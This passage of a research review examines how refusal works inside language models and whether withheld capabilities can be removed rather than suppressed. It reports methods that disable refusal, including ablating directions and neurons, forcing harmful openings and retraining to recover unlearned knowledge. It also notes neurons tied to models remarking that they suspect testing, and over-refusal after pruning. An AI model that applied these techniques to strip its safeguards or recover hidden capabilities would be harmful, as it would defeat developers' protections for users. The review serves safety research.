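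Steering along any of these directions nevertheless produced a similar trade-off. Stronger steering made the models refuse more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. At high strength, the direction for requests that treat the model as a person made a Gemma model refuse every harmful prompt and 97% of the harmless ones. The choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal. Some replies stressed that the model is not human, some expressed confusion and others gave a moral judgement.

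Geometry may explain part of this, because a push of size a along a direction with cosine similarity c to the main safety direction also moves the activations a × c along the safety direction. If c is 0.5, a push twice as large moves them as far along the safety direction as the original push would if applied directly along it. This explanation works less well for incomplete requests, whose direction had a similarity of only 0.13. The paper's own explanation relies on sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations down into a few interpretable features at a time. The categories shared a core of refusal features, and each also used more specialised ones for style and subject.

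Adding a direction works in much the same way across models, but the effect of removing one varies. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), removal cut refusal of harmful requests from 57.5% to zero in an OLMo model and from 100% to zero in a Qwen model, but only from 90% to 47.5% in a Llama model. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* also found that Llama's refusals partly survived removal, and suggests that the model has redundant paths. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) found that the newer Qwen3 8B, which reasons before answering, accepted more than half of the harmful requests only after at least three directions were removed.

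The number of directions that control refusal may partly depend on the training examples. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training on refusals with varied openings can spread refusal over more dimensions and make removing a single direction less effective. If most refusals in the training data begin with the same apology, a single direction may be enough to produce them.

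### From detection to refusal

A direction describes a pattern in the activations but not which parts of the network produce it. Gregory Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, tried to find those parts. His main example is Qwen3-8B, a Chinese model that refuses some political questions, and he also studied safety refusals in other models. He wrote 120 pairs of political prompts that match in form, such as a question about Tiananmen Square in 1989 and the same question about the Berlin Wall. In his account, refusal develops in four steps:

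1. Detection. Nearly halfway through the network, the activations begin to distinguish sensitive prompts from their controls. The signal depends on context, so the same place name scored 6.2 in a question about tourism and 8.2 in a political one.
2. Gate. Just after this, one of the model's 1,152 attention heads attends to the sensitive word and adds a vector to the activations. On the control prompt, the same head attends to punctuation.
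3. Amplification. Several layers later, other heads strengthen this signal. They attend to formatting and position, not to the content of the request.
4. Output. Many heads in the last layers turn the signal into a high probability for the first words of a refusal.

Detection alone does not determine whether a model refuses. One political question with a detection score of 8.19 received a factual answer, while another with a score of 7.76 received a refusal.

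Frank identified the gate head with a swap test. He ran the model on a sensitive prompt and its paired control, stored a head's activations from each run, and then ran both prompts again with the activations exchanged. The head is to some degree necessary if inserting the control activation into the sensitive prompt weakens the refusal signal, and to some degree sufficient if the reverse swap strengthens it. Of ten candidates, the chosen head had the best combined score, which would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times.

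The effect is real but very small. In Qwen3-8B, swapping the head's activation weakened the refusal signal by 1.1% in one direction and strengthened it by 0.3% in the other. Silencing the head weakened five of six amplifiers by 5 to 26%. In a separate comparison, silencing the gate weakened the later heads by 10.5% on average, against 3.9% for ten randomly chosen heads. Because swapping the head's activation changed the refusal signal by only about 1%, the head looks more like one contributor among many in this model than like the thermostat Frank compares it to, which produces no heat but controls what does.

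The dose-response experiment produced much larger effects. Frank took the average difference between sensitive and control activations at the detection stage and subtracted it in increasing amounts. Refusals on the eight prompts about Tiananmen fell from 100% to zero along a smooth S-shaped curve, with the model giving evasive answers at intermediate amounts and factual ones at the largest. Adding the difference made the model refuse six of eight questions about internal party politics, but none about Hong Kong. These are political refusals, but in the small model Phi-4-mini, weakening the signal on safety prompts turned refusals into harmful guidance.

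A gate should show this graded response, but Frank changed the detection signal, not the gate head. In the terms used for patients, he made the sign harder to recognise, which is closer to cue failure than to control failure. The curve shows that refusal depends on how strongly the model registers the topic, but not that one head makes the decision. Frank also found that encoding a request in a cipher nearly silenced the gate in one model.

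Frank found a candidate gate head in each of nine models, which came from six developers and had 2 to 32 billion parameters. He traced the effect on amplifiers in only three of them. The swap effects ranged from 1.0 to 8.4%. In the Llama model, the best candidate changed from a head in layer 13 to one in layer 27 when he increased the number of prompt pairs from 16 to 120, which suggests that circuits found with only a few examples can be unreliable.

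Single heads also matter less in larger models. Removing the most important head had a weaker effect in the larger model of each pair, by a factor of 17 in Phi, 8 in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen. The swap effect also shrank with size in Phi and Gemma, but grew from 1.1% to 3.2% in Qwen. These results suggest that larger models spread control over more heads, though the trend is tentative because it rests on only three pairs of models.

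### A few neurons and the wording of refusals

Each layer also contains a feed-forward network, which processes every token position separately. Several studies from 2026 look for refusal in the individual units, or neurons, of these networks. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) switched off 0.1% of these neurons in eight Llama and Qwen models. The refusal rate on 100 harmful requests fell in every model, and by more than half in six of them. The largest fall was from 87% to 2%, in Qwen2.5-7B, and the smallest relative fall was from 90% to 58%, in Qwen2.5-3B.

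The replies remained coherent, and the study concludes that the neurons form a "refusal gate overlaid on an otherwise capable model". Nous Research's *Model Neuroscience*, a summary of the same work, adds that MMLU scores did not change. But a judge model's ratings of how harmful the replies were rose by an average of only 6% for the Llama models and 31% for the Qwen models. Apparently, many of the replies that no longer counted as refusals were still not very harmful.

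Nous Research also reports that the same intervention hardly affected base models. It infers that the structure already exists after pretraining and that later training connects it to a gate. The result fits this idea, but the intervention should have little effect on base models either way, because a model that has not learned to refuse has little refusal to remove.

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, measured the refusal gap, which is the average score the model gives to words that open a refusal, such as "Sorry", minus the average score for words that open a helpful answer, such as "Sure". In Qwen3-4B, switching off 50 of about 350,000 neurons reduced this gap by 64%. Switching off 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2%.

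The form of the reply changed for 80% of 520 harmful requests, but the model complied with only three, each time with a disclaimer. In 57% of cases it replaced its stock refusal with a warning that the act was illegal or unethical, and in another 18% the reply was hedged and hard to classify. The model still gave warnings after 500 neurons were removed. Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons control superficial refusal phrases, and that the model also has a more robust tendency to warn, which they attribute to pretraining.

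The same paper reports a quite different count for a small set of prompts, which the researchers had also used to find the neurons. On these prompts, removing the 50 neurons turned 12 of 14 refusals into "compliance". That test used only the first 60 tokens of each reply, and it may have counted warnings as compliance if they did not begin like refusals. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), removing a set of features from Gemma-2-9B also changed the wording of replies. Of 20 refusals, 15 remained refusals, three became deflections and two became replies that were neither, and the model usually still avoided giving harmful content. A fall in the refusal rate is therefore not enough to show that the model gave harmful answers.

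Liu and colleagues applied the same method to eight behaviours, and switching off the neurons it identified had a large effect on only two, refusal and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong). They argue that in both cases post-training opposes a tendency from pretraining. Switching off the neurons had no effect on the other six, which included the choice of language, arithmetic and recalling facts. If this holds in other models, post-training adds a concentrated control mainly where it has to inhibit an existing tendency.

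However, the refusal gap cannot show how that control works. It is the difference between two scores, so a neuron can widen it by making refusals more likely or helpful answers less likely. Liu and colleagues report neurons of both kinds, but their measure cannot distinguish suppressing the answer from strengthening a competing response. The location of the control also varies, and the same method had no effect on refusal in Gemma-2-9B.

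### Backups, written reasoning and first words

Some refusal components are inactive until others fail. Prakash, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, searched two models for sets of features whose removal turned a refusal into compliance. They found evidence of redundant features that stayed dormant unless the researchers suppressed earlier ones. Similarly, the grasp reflex seems to be inhibited by several routes, so damage to one does not always release it. This redundancy complicates ablation experiments, because a component that is solely responsible for refusal in the intact model can still appear unimportant if a backup takes over when it is removed.

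Many recent models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and this reasoning can act as another backup. Yang and colleagues tested one such model, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, on 100 harmful requests that it had always refused. They steered its activations away from refusal and separately varied the reasoning it had to answer from. The table shows how often the model then complied.

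| Reasoning in front of the answer | No steering | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original reasoning | 0% | 39% |
| Reasoning written under steering | 48% | 94% |

Neither route is the whole mechanism. The model complied with at most 39 + 48 = 87 requests when only one was changed, but with 94 when both were. For at least seven requests, therefore, either the activations or the reasoning alone was enough to maintain the refusal. Steering with no reasoning produced 70% compliance. Yang and colleagues take this to mean that the original reasoning actively restores the refusal, although they did not report how often the model complies with neither reasoning nor steering. The results also come from a single model.

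The third complication is that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, according to *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* by Bach, Nguyen and colleagues. They compared the next-token probabilities of a safety-trained model with those of its base model, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. On harmful requests, the divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start of the reply to about 0.5 later on.

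Bach and colleagues trace this to the way models learn. Training minimises a sum with one term for each token:

loss = −Σ log P(token t | request and earlier tokens)

The first tokens influence every later prediction, so they receive a strong training signal, while later tokens receive a weaker one. The signal would probably weaken somewhat at later tokens even with thorough training, because once a reply has begun "I'm sorry, but", the base model can also predict how it continues.

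A better test is to force the reply to start differently. When researchers made a Llama model begin with the first four tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully in 47.5% of cases. They reduced this rate to 0.2% by penalising, at each step, tokens to which the base model assigned a higher probability than the safety-trained model did. Performance on most other tests changed by no more than a point or two. Training a different Llama model on the same principle reduced the success rate of forced openings from 23.0% to 0.5%.

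Forcing a model to begin a harmful answer partly tests whether refusals merely outcompete such answers. If the opening words were the only obstacle, the model should nearly always continue once it has been made to say them. It continued in less than half of the cases, so something else also held it back, although measuring how much would require the base model's rate for comparison. The weakness resembles that of a person who can refrain from starting an action but often fails to stop one already under way.

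### What else the controls hold back

Post-training also discourages conduct other than harmful answers, such as stereotyping. In *Modeling Implicit Conflict Monitoring Mechanisms Against Stereotypes in LLMs* (2026), the first version of *I Can Debias*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues looked for neurons that keep stereotypes out of a model's answers. They chose neurons that responded consistently across biased answers and consistently across unbiased ones, but differently between the two groups. After they switched these neurons off, more than 90% of the answers from three models were biased.

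The damage extended beyond stereotypes, as accuracy on MMLU fell from 63% to 52% in one Llama model, from 61% to 44% in another and from 57% to 46% in a Mistral model. Zhang and colleagues call the neurons conflict monitors and offer the anterior cingulate cortex as a "conceptual analogy". But their method never measures conflict, so it would also select neurons that simply favour a cautious answer. Hu comes closer to measuring it. In a model that handles images and text, he found a group of features that responded to conflict in the Stroop task. Removing them increased errors on conflicting items and hardly affected the others.

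Refusal also shares components with a behaviour that seems unrelated to it: models sometimes write that they suspect they are being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) found neurons that support such remarks and showed that intervening on them also reduces refusal. Refusal fell even on questions where the model made no such remark with or without the intervention, so losing the remark cannot be the whole reason, and the neurons apparently contribute to both behaviours.

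Kim and colleagues report the broadest side effects. After removing the refusal direction from their three models, they asked the models to rate how far various things have minds, on a scale from 0 to 10. Ratings rose by 2.3 points for chatbots, 2.1 for technology such as robots, 2.3 for natural things such as the ocean and 1.6 for animals. The models also attributed more consciousness and agency to themselves, and their belief in God rose by 2.9 points. Before the change, they had rated animals, objects and chatbots lower than a sample of 500 people did, but afterwards they rated all of these except animals higher.

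The models answered over 99% of the questions before and after the direction was removed, so the low initial ratings were not disguised refusals. Removing the direction might have made the models more likely to agree with any statement or to give higher numbers. The smaller rise for human minds (0.7 points) is evidence against this, but those ratings may have had less room to rise.

Kim and colleagues have separate evidence that training created the link. In the base version of one Llama model, the directions for safety and for attributing minds were 97 degrees apart, which is almost a right angle. In the trained version the angle was 122 degrees, so moving towards safety also meant moving away from attributing minds. The developers may well have wanted to stop chatbots from claiming to be conscious, but the same control also seems to make the model underrate the minds of animals, which they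 are less likely to have wanted.

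## Whether a refused capability can be removed instead of held back

Anyone who disables a model's refusal can use the abilities it held back. Developers cannot prevent this with open models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. Such models would be safer without the dangerous abilities, which researchers have tried to remove by further training, training a new model to imitate the old one, filtering the pretraining text and deleting parameters. To judge these methods, researchers need to tell whether an ability is missing or only hidden.

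### Relearning as a test of removal

A refusal rate can't show whether a capability has been removed, because a chatbot that knows how to make a toxic gas may refuse as reliably as one that doesn't. Nearly identical outputs can't show this either, as Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a small model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model, the "oracle", on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's next-token probabilities in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they trained both on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle. A third model, which had started from random parameters and learned only to copy the oracle, was about as slow as the oracle.

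Removal therefore needs a different measurement:

relearning ratio = (training the treated model needs to reach a given score) / (training a model that never had the ability needs)

If the untaught model needs 1,000 steps to learn the ability and the treated model needs 20 to relearn it, the ratio is 0.02 and most of the ability was still there. After complete removal, the ratio should be close to 1. As with rapid reacquisition in animals, the 20 steps mean little without the untaught model for comparison.

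Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, do not need this baseline. They count a fact as removed only if the mutual information between the fact and the model's parameters is zero. For example, if a model has truly lost the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, its parameters would not have been predictably different had the year been 1949. To estimate how much information remains, they make a model "forget" a set of facts that are unrelated to one another, retrain it on four fifths of them and test it on the rest. Learning the date of one event does not reveal the date of another, so any recovery on the facts left out of retraining must come from information that was still in the model.

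Slow relearning can also be misleading, because a broken model learns slowly too. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes relearning attacks on 11 treated versions of a Llama model. Some regained little of the forgotten knowledge, but only because their general behaviour had collapsed. The result also depends on how researchers retrain the model, so Lee and colleagues tried several learning rates and counted the fastest recovery. In *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026), a method designed to slow relearning in an image generator lost its advantage when the retraining used Adam, a standard training algorithm. Someone may always find a faster attack, so the measured amount of retraining is only an upper limit on what an attacker would need.

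### Unlearning and its limits

Unlearning methods train a finished model further so that it loses chosen knowledge. One of them, gradient difference, minimises

loss = −L(forget) + a × L(retain)

Here L is the model's prediction error on the text it should forget or retain, and a sets the balance between the two. Training makes the model worse at predicting the text it should forget while keeping it good at predicting the text it should retain. Another method, RMU, pushes the model's activations on dangerous text in a random direction and leaves its activations on other text unchanged.

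Deeb and Roger tested both methods, and a third that trains on wrong answers, mainly on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The facts included the dates of twentieth-century events and answers to questions related to dangerous biology. After retraining on 628 questions, the models recovered at least 88% of their original accuracy on the 157 left out of the retraining. A model that once scored 70% would therefore score at least about 62%, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. Their results also suggest that newly taught facts are easier to unlearn than facts from pretraining, so tests that use new facts may overstate how well a method works.

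Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested two unlearning methods and found that training on unrelated data brought models almost back to their performance before unlearning. In some cases, rephrasing a question or adding five examples to the prompt raised accuracy more than tenfold. Recovery after unrelated training is better evidence of hidden knowledge than fast relearning, because unrelated text cannot teach a model virology. This recovery resembles the return of an extinguished fear without another shock.

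More recent methods have not solved the problem. In the TRIAGE experiments, a model treated with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy after modest retraining, and one treated with a newer variant regained 30. A judge model rated the method in *BLADE* (2026) best of eight on one test of forgetting, but it too became less effective when the researchers retrained the model on the forgotten material. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports some progress. It compares methods at equal levels of forgetting and finds that one addition consistently reduces how much the model relearns.

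### Copying a model without its hidden abilities

Lee and colleagues' third model suggests distillation as a remedy. Distillation means training one model to reproduce another's outputs, and companies already use it to make cheaper versions of their models. An ability that a model has but never shows leaves little trace in its outputs, so a copy that starts from random parameters should not acquire it. Lee and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning to models and then distilled them into new ones. The new models relearned the unwanted ability much more slowly than the models they were distilled from, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never had it.

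Training a copy from scratch is expensive, so they also tried a compromise called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation:

new parameters = (1 − α) × old parameters + α × β × random noise

The model is unchanged when α is 0 and starts from scratch when α and β are both 1. Higher values of α slowed relearning, but repairing the model then took more compute. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80% as much compute.

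These results come from small models and artificial tasks, such as forgetting Korean or multiplication. UNDO also slowed relearning in a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, tested on questions about hazardous biology and hacking. But MMLU scores fell by 4.88% on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they did too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

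### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

The most direct approach is never to teach the model the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance*, training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They searched every document for a list of terms connected with biological threats. The stricter version of their filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, which was 8.42% of the main pretraining documents. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last phase of pretraining and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

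The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on proxy questions for dangerous biological knowledge, and about equally well on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then trained them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, in 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood this training more than ten times as long as models with the best existing protection added after pretraining. Circuit breaking, one such protection, trains a model to scramble its activations on dangerous text. Even retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

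A filtered model can still learn, so the same training would eventually teach it the subject, but an attacker would have to start from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues admit that someone who can run 100 steps of training can probably run thousands, and they expect the main obstacle to be getting good training data. Their biology material came from a collection of datasets and tests that cost over $200,000 to make.

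Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered single tokens instead of whole documents from training data, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. A history article with one sentence about a disease then loses only that sentence. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text as badly as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

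They also measured relearning, meaning how many tokens of medical training a model needed to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. The largest token-filtered model needed 13 times as many as a model treated with RMU. With document filtering, the factor was only 1.5. The advantage over RMU grew with model size, which is encouraging, although these models are far smaller than commercial ones.

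Filtering dangerous text out of training data requires finding it first. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an alternative called SGTM, which steers what a model learns from such text into a designated set of parameters that developers can later delete. The resulting model took as many steps to relearn the material as one trained on strictly filtered data. Its general performance was slightly worse, but it relearned more slowly than equally weakened models, so general damage doesn't explain the slow relearning.

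### Deleting the parameters behind harmful answers

Orgad and colleagues tried to locate the production of harmful answers in models that had already learned to refuse. They began with 412 harmful answers written by a jailbroken version of each model. For every parameter W, they calculated

score = W × (gradient of the loss with respect to W)

The loss is low when the model gives the harmful answer a high probability, and the gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as W increases. Setting W to zero changes the loss by roughly minus the score. For example, if W is 0.5 and the gradient is −0.2, the score is 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.1, so deleting W raises the loss by about 0.1 and makes the harmful answer less likely. Parameters with strongly negative scores therefore support harmful answers, while those with positive scores suppress them.

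Some of these parameters also matter for harmless tasks, so the researchers calculated scores on ordinary instructions too. Here they ignored the sign, since any large influence could be worth protecting. They then deleted the difference between two sets:

deleted parameters = (top q for harmful answers) − (top p for ordinary tasks)

In the Llama model, q was 0.004% and p was 0.07%. Across models, the deletion covered about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

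The deletion greatly lowered harmfulness scores under every type of attack. These scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how far an answer gives specific help with a harmful request. The deletion worked less well on new requests than on ones similar to those used to choose the parameters. When refusal was disabled and the first words of a harmful answer were supplied, it could cut the Llama model's score by 97% on similar requests, but on new ones the score fell only from 0.67 to 0.35. Deleting the same number of random parameters of similar size had practically no effect. The method also failed to isolate factual knowledge, because deleting the parameters for trivia answers weakened harmful answers roughly in proportion.

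Deleting parameters chosen using one kind of harmful request also reduced other kinds of harmful answer. For example, deleting those chosen using malware requests reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, even though the researchers had excluded requests that combined the two categories being compared. The model therefore seems to use some of the same parameters for many kinds of harmful answer.

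The pruned models largely kept the ability to recognise and explain harm, but they refused nearly every request to explain why something was harmful, so the researchers had to supply the first words of the explanation. On a five-point scale, the quality of these explanations fell from 4.6 to 4.2 in the Llama model and from 5.0 to 3.9 in a Qwen model. The Llama model still recognised all the harmful requests, but it also classed 32% of harmless ones as harmful, up from 2% before pruning.

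After further training on just 30 examples, the pruned model gave harmful answers again, but many were less useful than they looked. When asked for a tool that writes fake reviews, it gave a name and a one-sentence description, while the unpruned model gave a full specification after the same training. Orgad and colleagues compared recovery only with unpruned models, not with a model that had never had the ability, so their data do not give a relearning ratio. But 30 examples could hardly teach a model the facts it needs to answer a wide range of other requests, so most of the knowledge must have survived the pruning.

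Si, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted far more, up to about 3% of a model's parameters, in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*. The title refers to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains small subnetworks that account for most of its performance on a given task. They scored each parameter by multiplying its size by the size of the activations it receives while the model writes its answer. They then compared the scores for unsafe and safe answers, deleted part of the component where the difference was greatest, and repeated the process.

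Pruning a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters reduced unsafe answers from 22.8% to 1.17%. Over-refusal rose from 22.7% to 46.0%, and a rating of general usefulness fell from 8.07 to 7.13 out of 10. Si and colleagues describe the method as removing unsafe subnetworks, but they found that the pruned model still recognises unsafe requests and puts more probability on refusing them. Strengthening refusal without removing the capability would produce the same figures, so showing removal would require a relearning test.

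Orgad and colleagues also applied their method to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad advice makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. They used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice about dangerous sports. For each kind, they trained a model on 5,000 examples, had it answer 1,000 further prompts and used the answers to choose which parameters to delete. They then deleted those parameters from the original model and repeated the training. The pruned models learned the bad advice just as well, but their bad behaviour spread less to other subjects. Deleting parameters chosen with one kind of advice often reduced the spread from another kind too. Deleting the parameters for harmful answers helped much less and only occasionally, so harmful answers and emergent misalignment seem to depend on largely different parts of the model.

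### What safety training changes behind the gate

Deletion worked better on the Llama chat model than on its base model, the version from before safety training. When the researchers allowed a loss of at most five percentage points on a trivia test, deletion reduced harmful answers by 92.2% in the chat model and 47.5% in the base model. If safety training only added a gate, deletion should work equally well on both. The pruned chat model also refused more often, which could explain part of the difference, so the researchers repeated the comparison on successive versions of Olmo 3 with refusal disabled. The table shows the results for a loss of at most ten points.

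| Last training stage | Harm score before deletion | Reduction after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.60 | 38.5% |
| Preference training | 0.64 | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.62 | 95.6% |

Before deletion, all three versions were about equally harmful once refusal was disabled, so the later training had not reduced the ability to produce harmful answers. The training had apparently concentrated that ability in parameters that matter less for other tasks, which Orgad and colleagues call mechanistic compression. The gate account is still right that the ability survives behind refusal, but training also seems to have reorganised it.

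Another possible explanation is that deletion might have strengthened refusal, if Orgad and colleagues' method of disabling it left part of it working. They infer from the extra refusals that some of the deleted parameters normally hold refusal back. But pruned models often produced incoherent text, which does not look like refusal, so this is unlikely to be the full explanation. The researchers also did not run a controlled experiment to separate the effects of safety training from those of further training in general. A Mistral model that had learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training showed a reduction of only 39.7%, which suggests that learning to follow instructions is not enough.

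Refusal still looks like a gate. Deleting the refusal parameters in five to seven consecutive layers, 11 to 16% of the total, disabled refusal as effectively as deleting them throughout the model. The researchers found no similarly narrow band of layers for harmful answers in any of the three models.

### What removal costs

Dangerous knowledge overlaps with useful knowledge. Rathi and Radford's token filter slightly reduced performance in biology, the subject closest to medicine, but not in other fields. Deletion can also change how a model responds to harmless requests that resemble refused ones. Orgad and colleagues' pruned Llama model refused 70.1% of ordinary questions about personal finance, up from 2.3%. The Qwen models nearly always answered, but one apologised first in 73% of cases.

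A model can learn to refuse questions about a subject that was filtered out of its pretraining data. When Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse medical questions, the one pretrained without medical tokens refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable increase on other questions. They suggest that it only had to tell familiar text from unfamiliar. But it was worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so developers could not easily have it refuse questions about one and answer questions about the other.

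A filtered model can also use knowledge it never learned if the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking prevented this. Combining it with filtering protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone, but no combination withstood retraining and a supplied abstract together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could also read it without a model's help. The help would matter more where the papers are hard to understand or combine, but multiple-choice questions hardly test those skills.

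Filtering has worked less well against toxic language and willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained on text filtered for toxic or harmful content sometimes resisted attacks less well, even after safety training. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small share of documents, but not for propensities, which don't depend on such facts. For example, a model can insult someone using words it learned from harmless text. The experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that deletion might limit a propensity, but they show only that the bad behaviour spread less during one round of training. They don't show how much further training it would take to bring the behaviour back.

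## What the comparison predicts for a disturbed model

Refusal could be a gate and still be hard to break, just as the door of a safe can be stronger than its walls. The prediction that a disturbed model will lose its refusals before its other abilities needs four premises:

1. The ability to give harmful answers survives safety training.
2. A mechanism separate from that ability holds it back.
3. This mechanism is smaller than the ability or has fewer backups.
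4. It acts only when the model recognises a cue, such as signs of harm in the request.

If the first three hold, a disturbance can disable refusal without damaging much else. If the fourth holds, even an undamaged model can fail to refuse a harmful request that it doesn't recognise as harmful.

### How well the evidence supports each premise

The evidence is strongest for the prediction that models keep the ability to give harmful answers. Models that refuse reliably, including many that have undergone unlearning, give harmful answers after a little retraining or once researchers disable refusal. The main exceptions are models that never saw the dangerous material in pretraining.

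There is also good evidence that a separate mechanism holds the ability back. Orgad and colleagues found what neurologists call a double dissociation, in which either of two functions can fail while the other survives. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, deleting refusal parameters cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 4% but left accuracy on trivia questions at 69%. Deleting the parameters behind harmful answers left refusals at 100%.

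Refusal is less separate from the model's judgement of harm. After losing refusal, the Qwen model recognised 63% of harmful requests as harmful, down from 99%, and a Llama model misjudged 39% of harmless requests, up from 2%. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports that removing refusal from the same Llama model lowered its accuracy on moral questions from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions had almost no effect. A single disturbance may therefore cause both control failure and knowledge loss.

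The prediction depends heavily on its weakest premise, that refusal is smaller or has fewer backups than the harmful ability it blocks. Suppose a disturbance knocks out each route independently with a probability of 20%. If refusal has one route and the harmful ability has three, refusal fails 20% of the time and the ability fails only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), so the model gives a harmful answer in about 20% of cases. If refusal has three routes and the ability has one, it does so in about 0.6% of cases.

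Some findings suggest that refusal is more vulnerable than ordinary language ability. Deletions in a few consecutive layers are enough to disable refusal, but not the ability to give harmful answers. In two of the models in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, the refusal direction lies among the dimensions in which activations vary least, so noise of equal size in every dimension might drown it out early. Ordinary language ability, by contrast, can be quite redundant. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, 1,305 of the 1,600 attention heads in a Llama model could be switched off one at a time without changing a word of its Cinderella story.

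Other findings suggest the opposite. In an OLMo model, the most important attention head supplied 11.7% of the heads' combined contribution to refusal, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. Frank describes a narrow trigger followed by widely spread amplifiers, so refusal may be fragile at one stage and robust at the next. Orgad and colleagues showed, by deleting parameters, that harmful answers can also depend on very few of them. The measured size of the refusal mechanism depends on the method, since one of their two ways of deleting refusal removed 2,600 times as many parameters as the other.

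Damage can also make a model refuse more, as Orgad and colleagues' deletions did. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, a damaged model began to describe a picture and then broke off with "I'm sorry, but I cannot fulfill this request". In these cases, refusal looks more like a default that remains when something else breaks.

The premise about cues has better support, with one puzzling exception. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* describes an experiment on GPT-OSS, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. When the researchers supplied reasoning that presented harmless requests as harmful, the model refused all seven. When the supplied reasoning excused harmful requests, the model answered six of ten.

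Orgad and colleagues found the exception when they deleted the parameters that the Qwen model used to classify requests as harmful. The model then called 99% of harmful requests harmless but still refused 81% of harmful requests. Refusal may rely on a different cue from the one the model uses to answer questions about harm, or the deletion may only have made the model answer "no" to all such questions.

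### A threshold model of refusal

A simple formula makes the four causes of failure precise. It is only an illustration and comes from no published study. The model refuses a request if

g × h − d + noise > 0

Here h is the harm that the model detects in the request, g is the strength of control, and d is the drive to comply. In the earlier formula for harmful compliance, g was instead the share of requests that the control stops. The noise varies from request to request and follows a bell curve with a mean of zero.

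Let g and d both be 2, and let the noise have a standard deviation of 1. A harmful request has an h of 2, so the sum without noise is 2 × 2 − 2 = 2. The model refuses unless the noise is below −2, which happens 2.3% of the time, so it refuses 97.7% of harmful requests. A harmless request has an h of 0 and a sum without noise of −2, so the model refuses 2.3% of them. The table shows what happens when one value changes.

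| Change | What it represents | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Undisturbed model | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Noise doubled | General disturbance | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| g halved | Control failure | 50% | 2.3% |
| h halved | Cue failure | 50% | 2.3% |
| d raised to 3 | Raised drive | 84.1% | 0.1% |
| h set to 1 for every request | Knowledge loss | 50% | 50% |

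The last row describes a model that can no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. If a model had lost only the information that a few things are harmful, its h would be lower for those things alone, and its errors would look like cue failure.

Doubling the noise and raising the drive have the same effect on harmful requests, so a test must include harmless requests to distinguish them. Noise makes over-refusal more common, while a raised drive makes it rarer. But the decrease is hard to detect because over-refusal is already rare. Given 100 harmless requests, the undisturbed model has a 10% chance of refusing none, and the model with the raised drive has an 87% chance. Given 1,000, the undisturbed model would refuse about 23 on average, and the model with the raised drive about one.

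Borderline requests are more informative. If h is 1, the undisturbed model refuses 50% of the time. Doubling the noise doesn't change this rate, because random errors in both directions cancel, but raising the drive lowers it to 15.9%.

No set of requests can separate control failure from cue failure in this model, because the formula contains only the product of g and h. At every level of harm, halving g changes the refusal rate by the same amount as halving h. Real cue failures may be easier to spot if they affect only certain kinds of request, such as those in a rare language.

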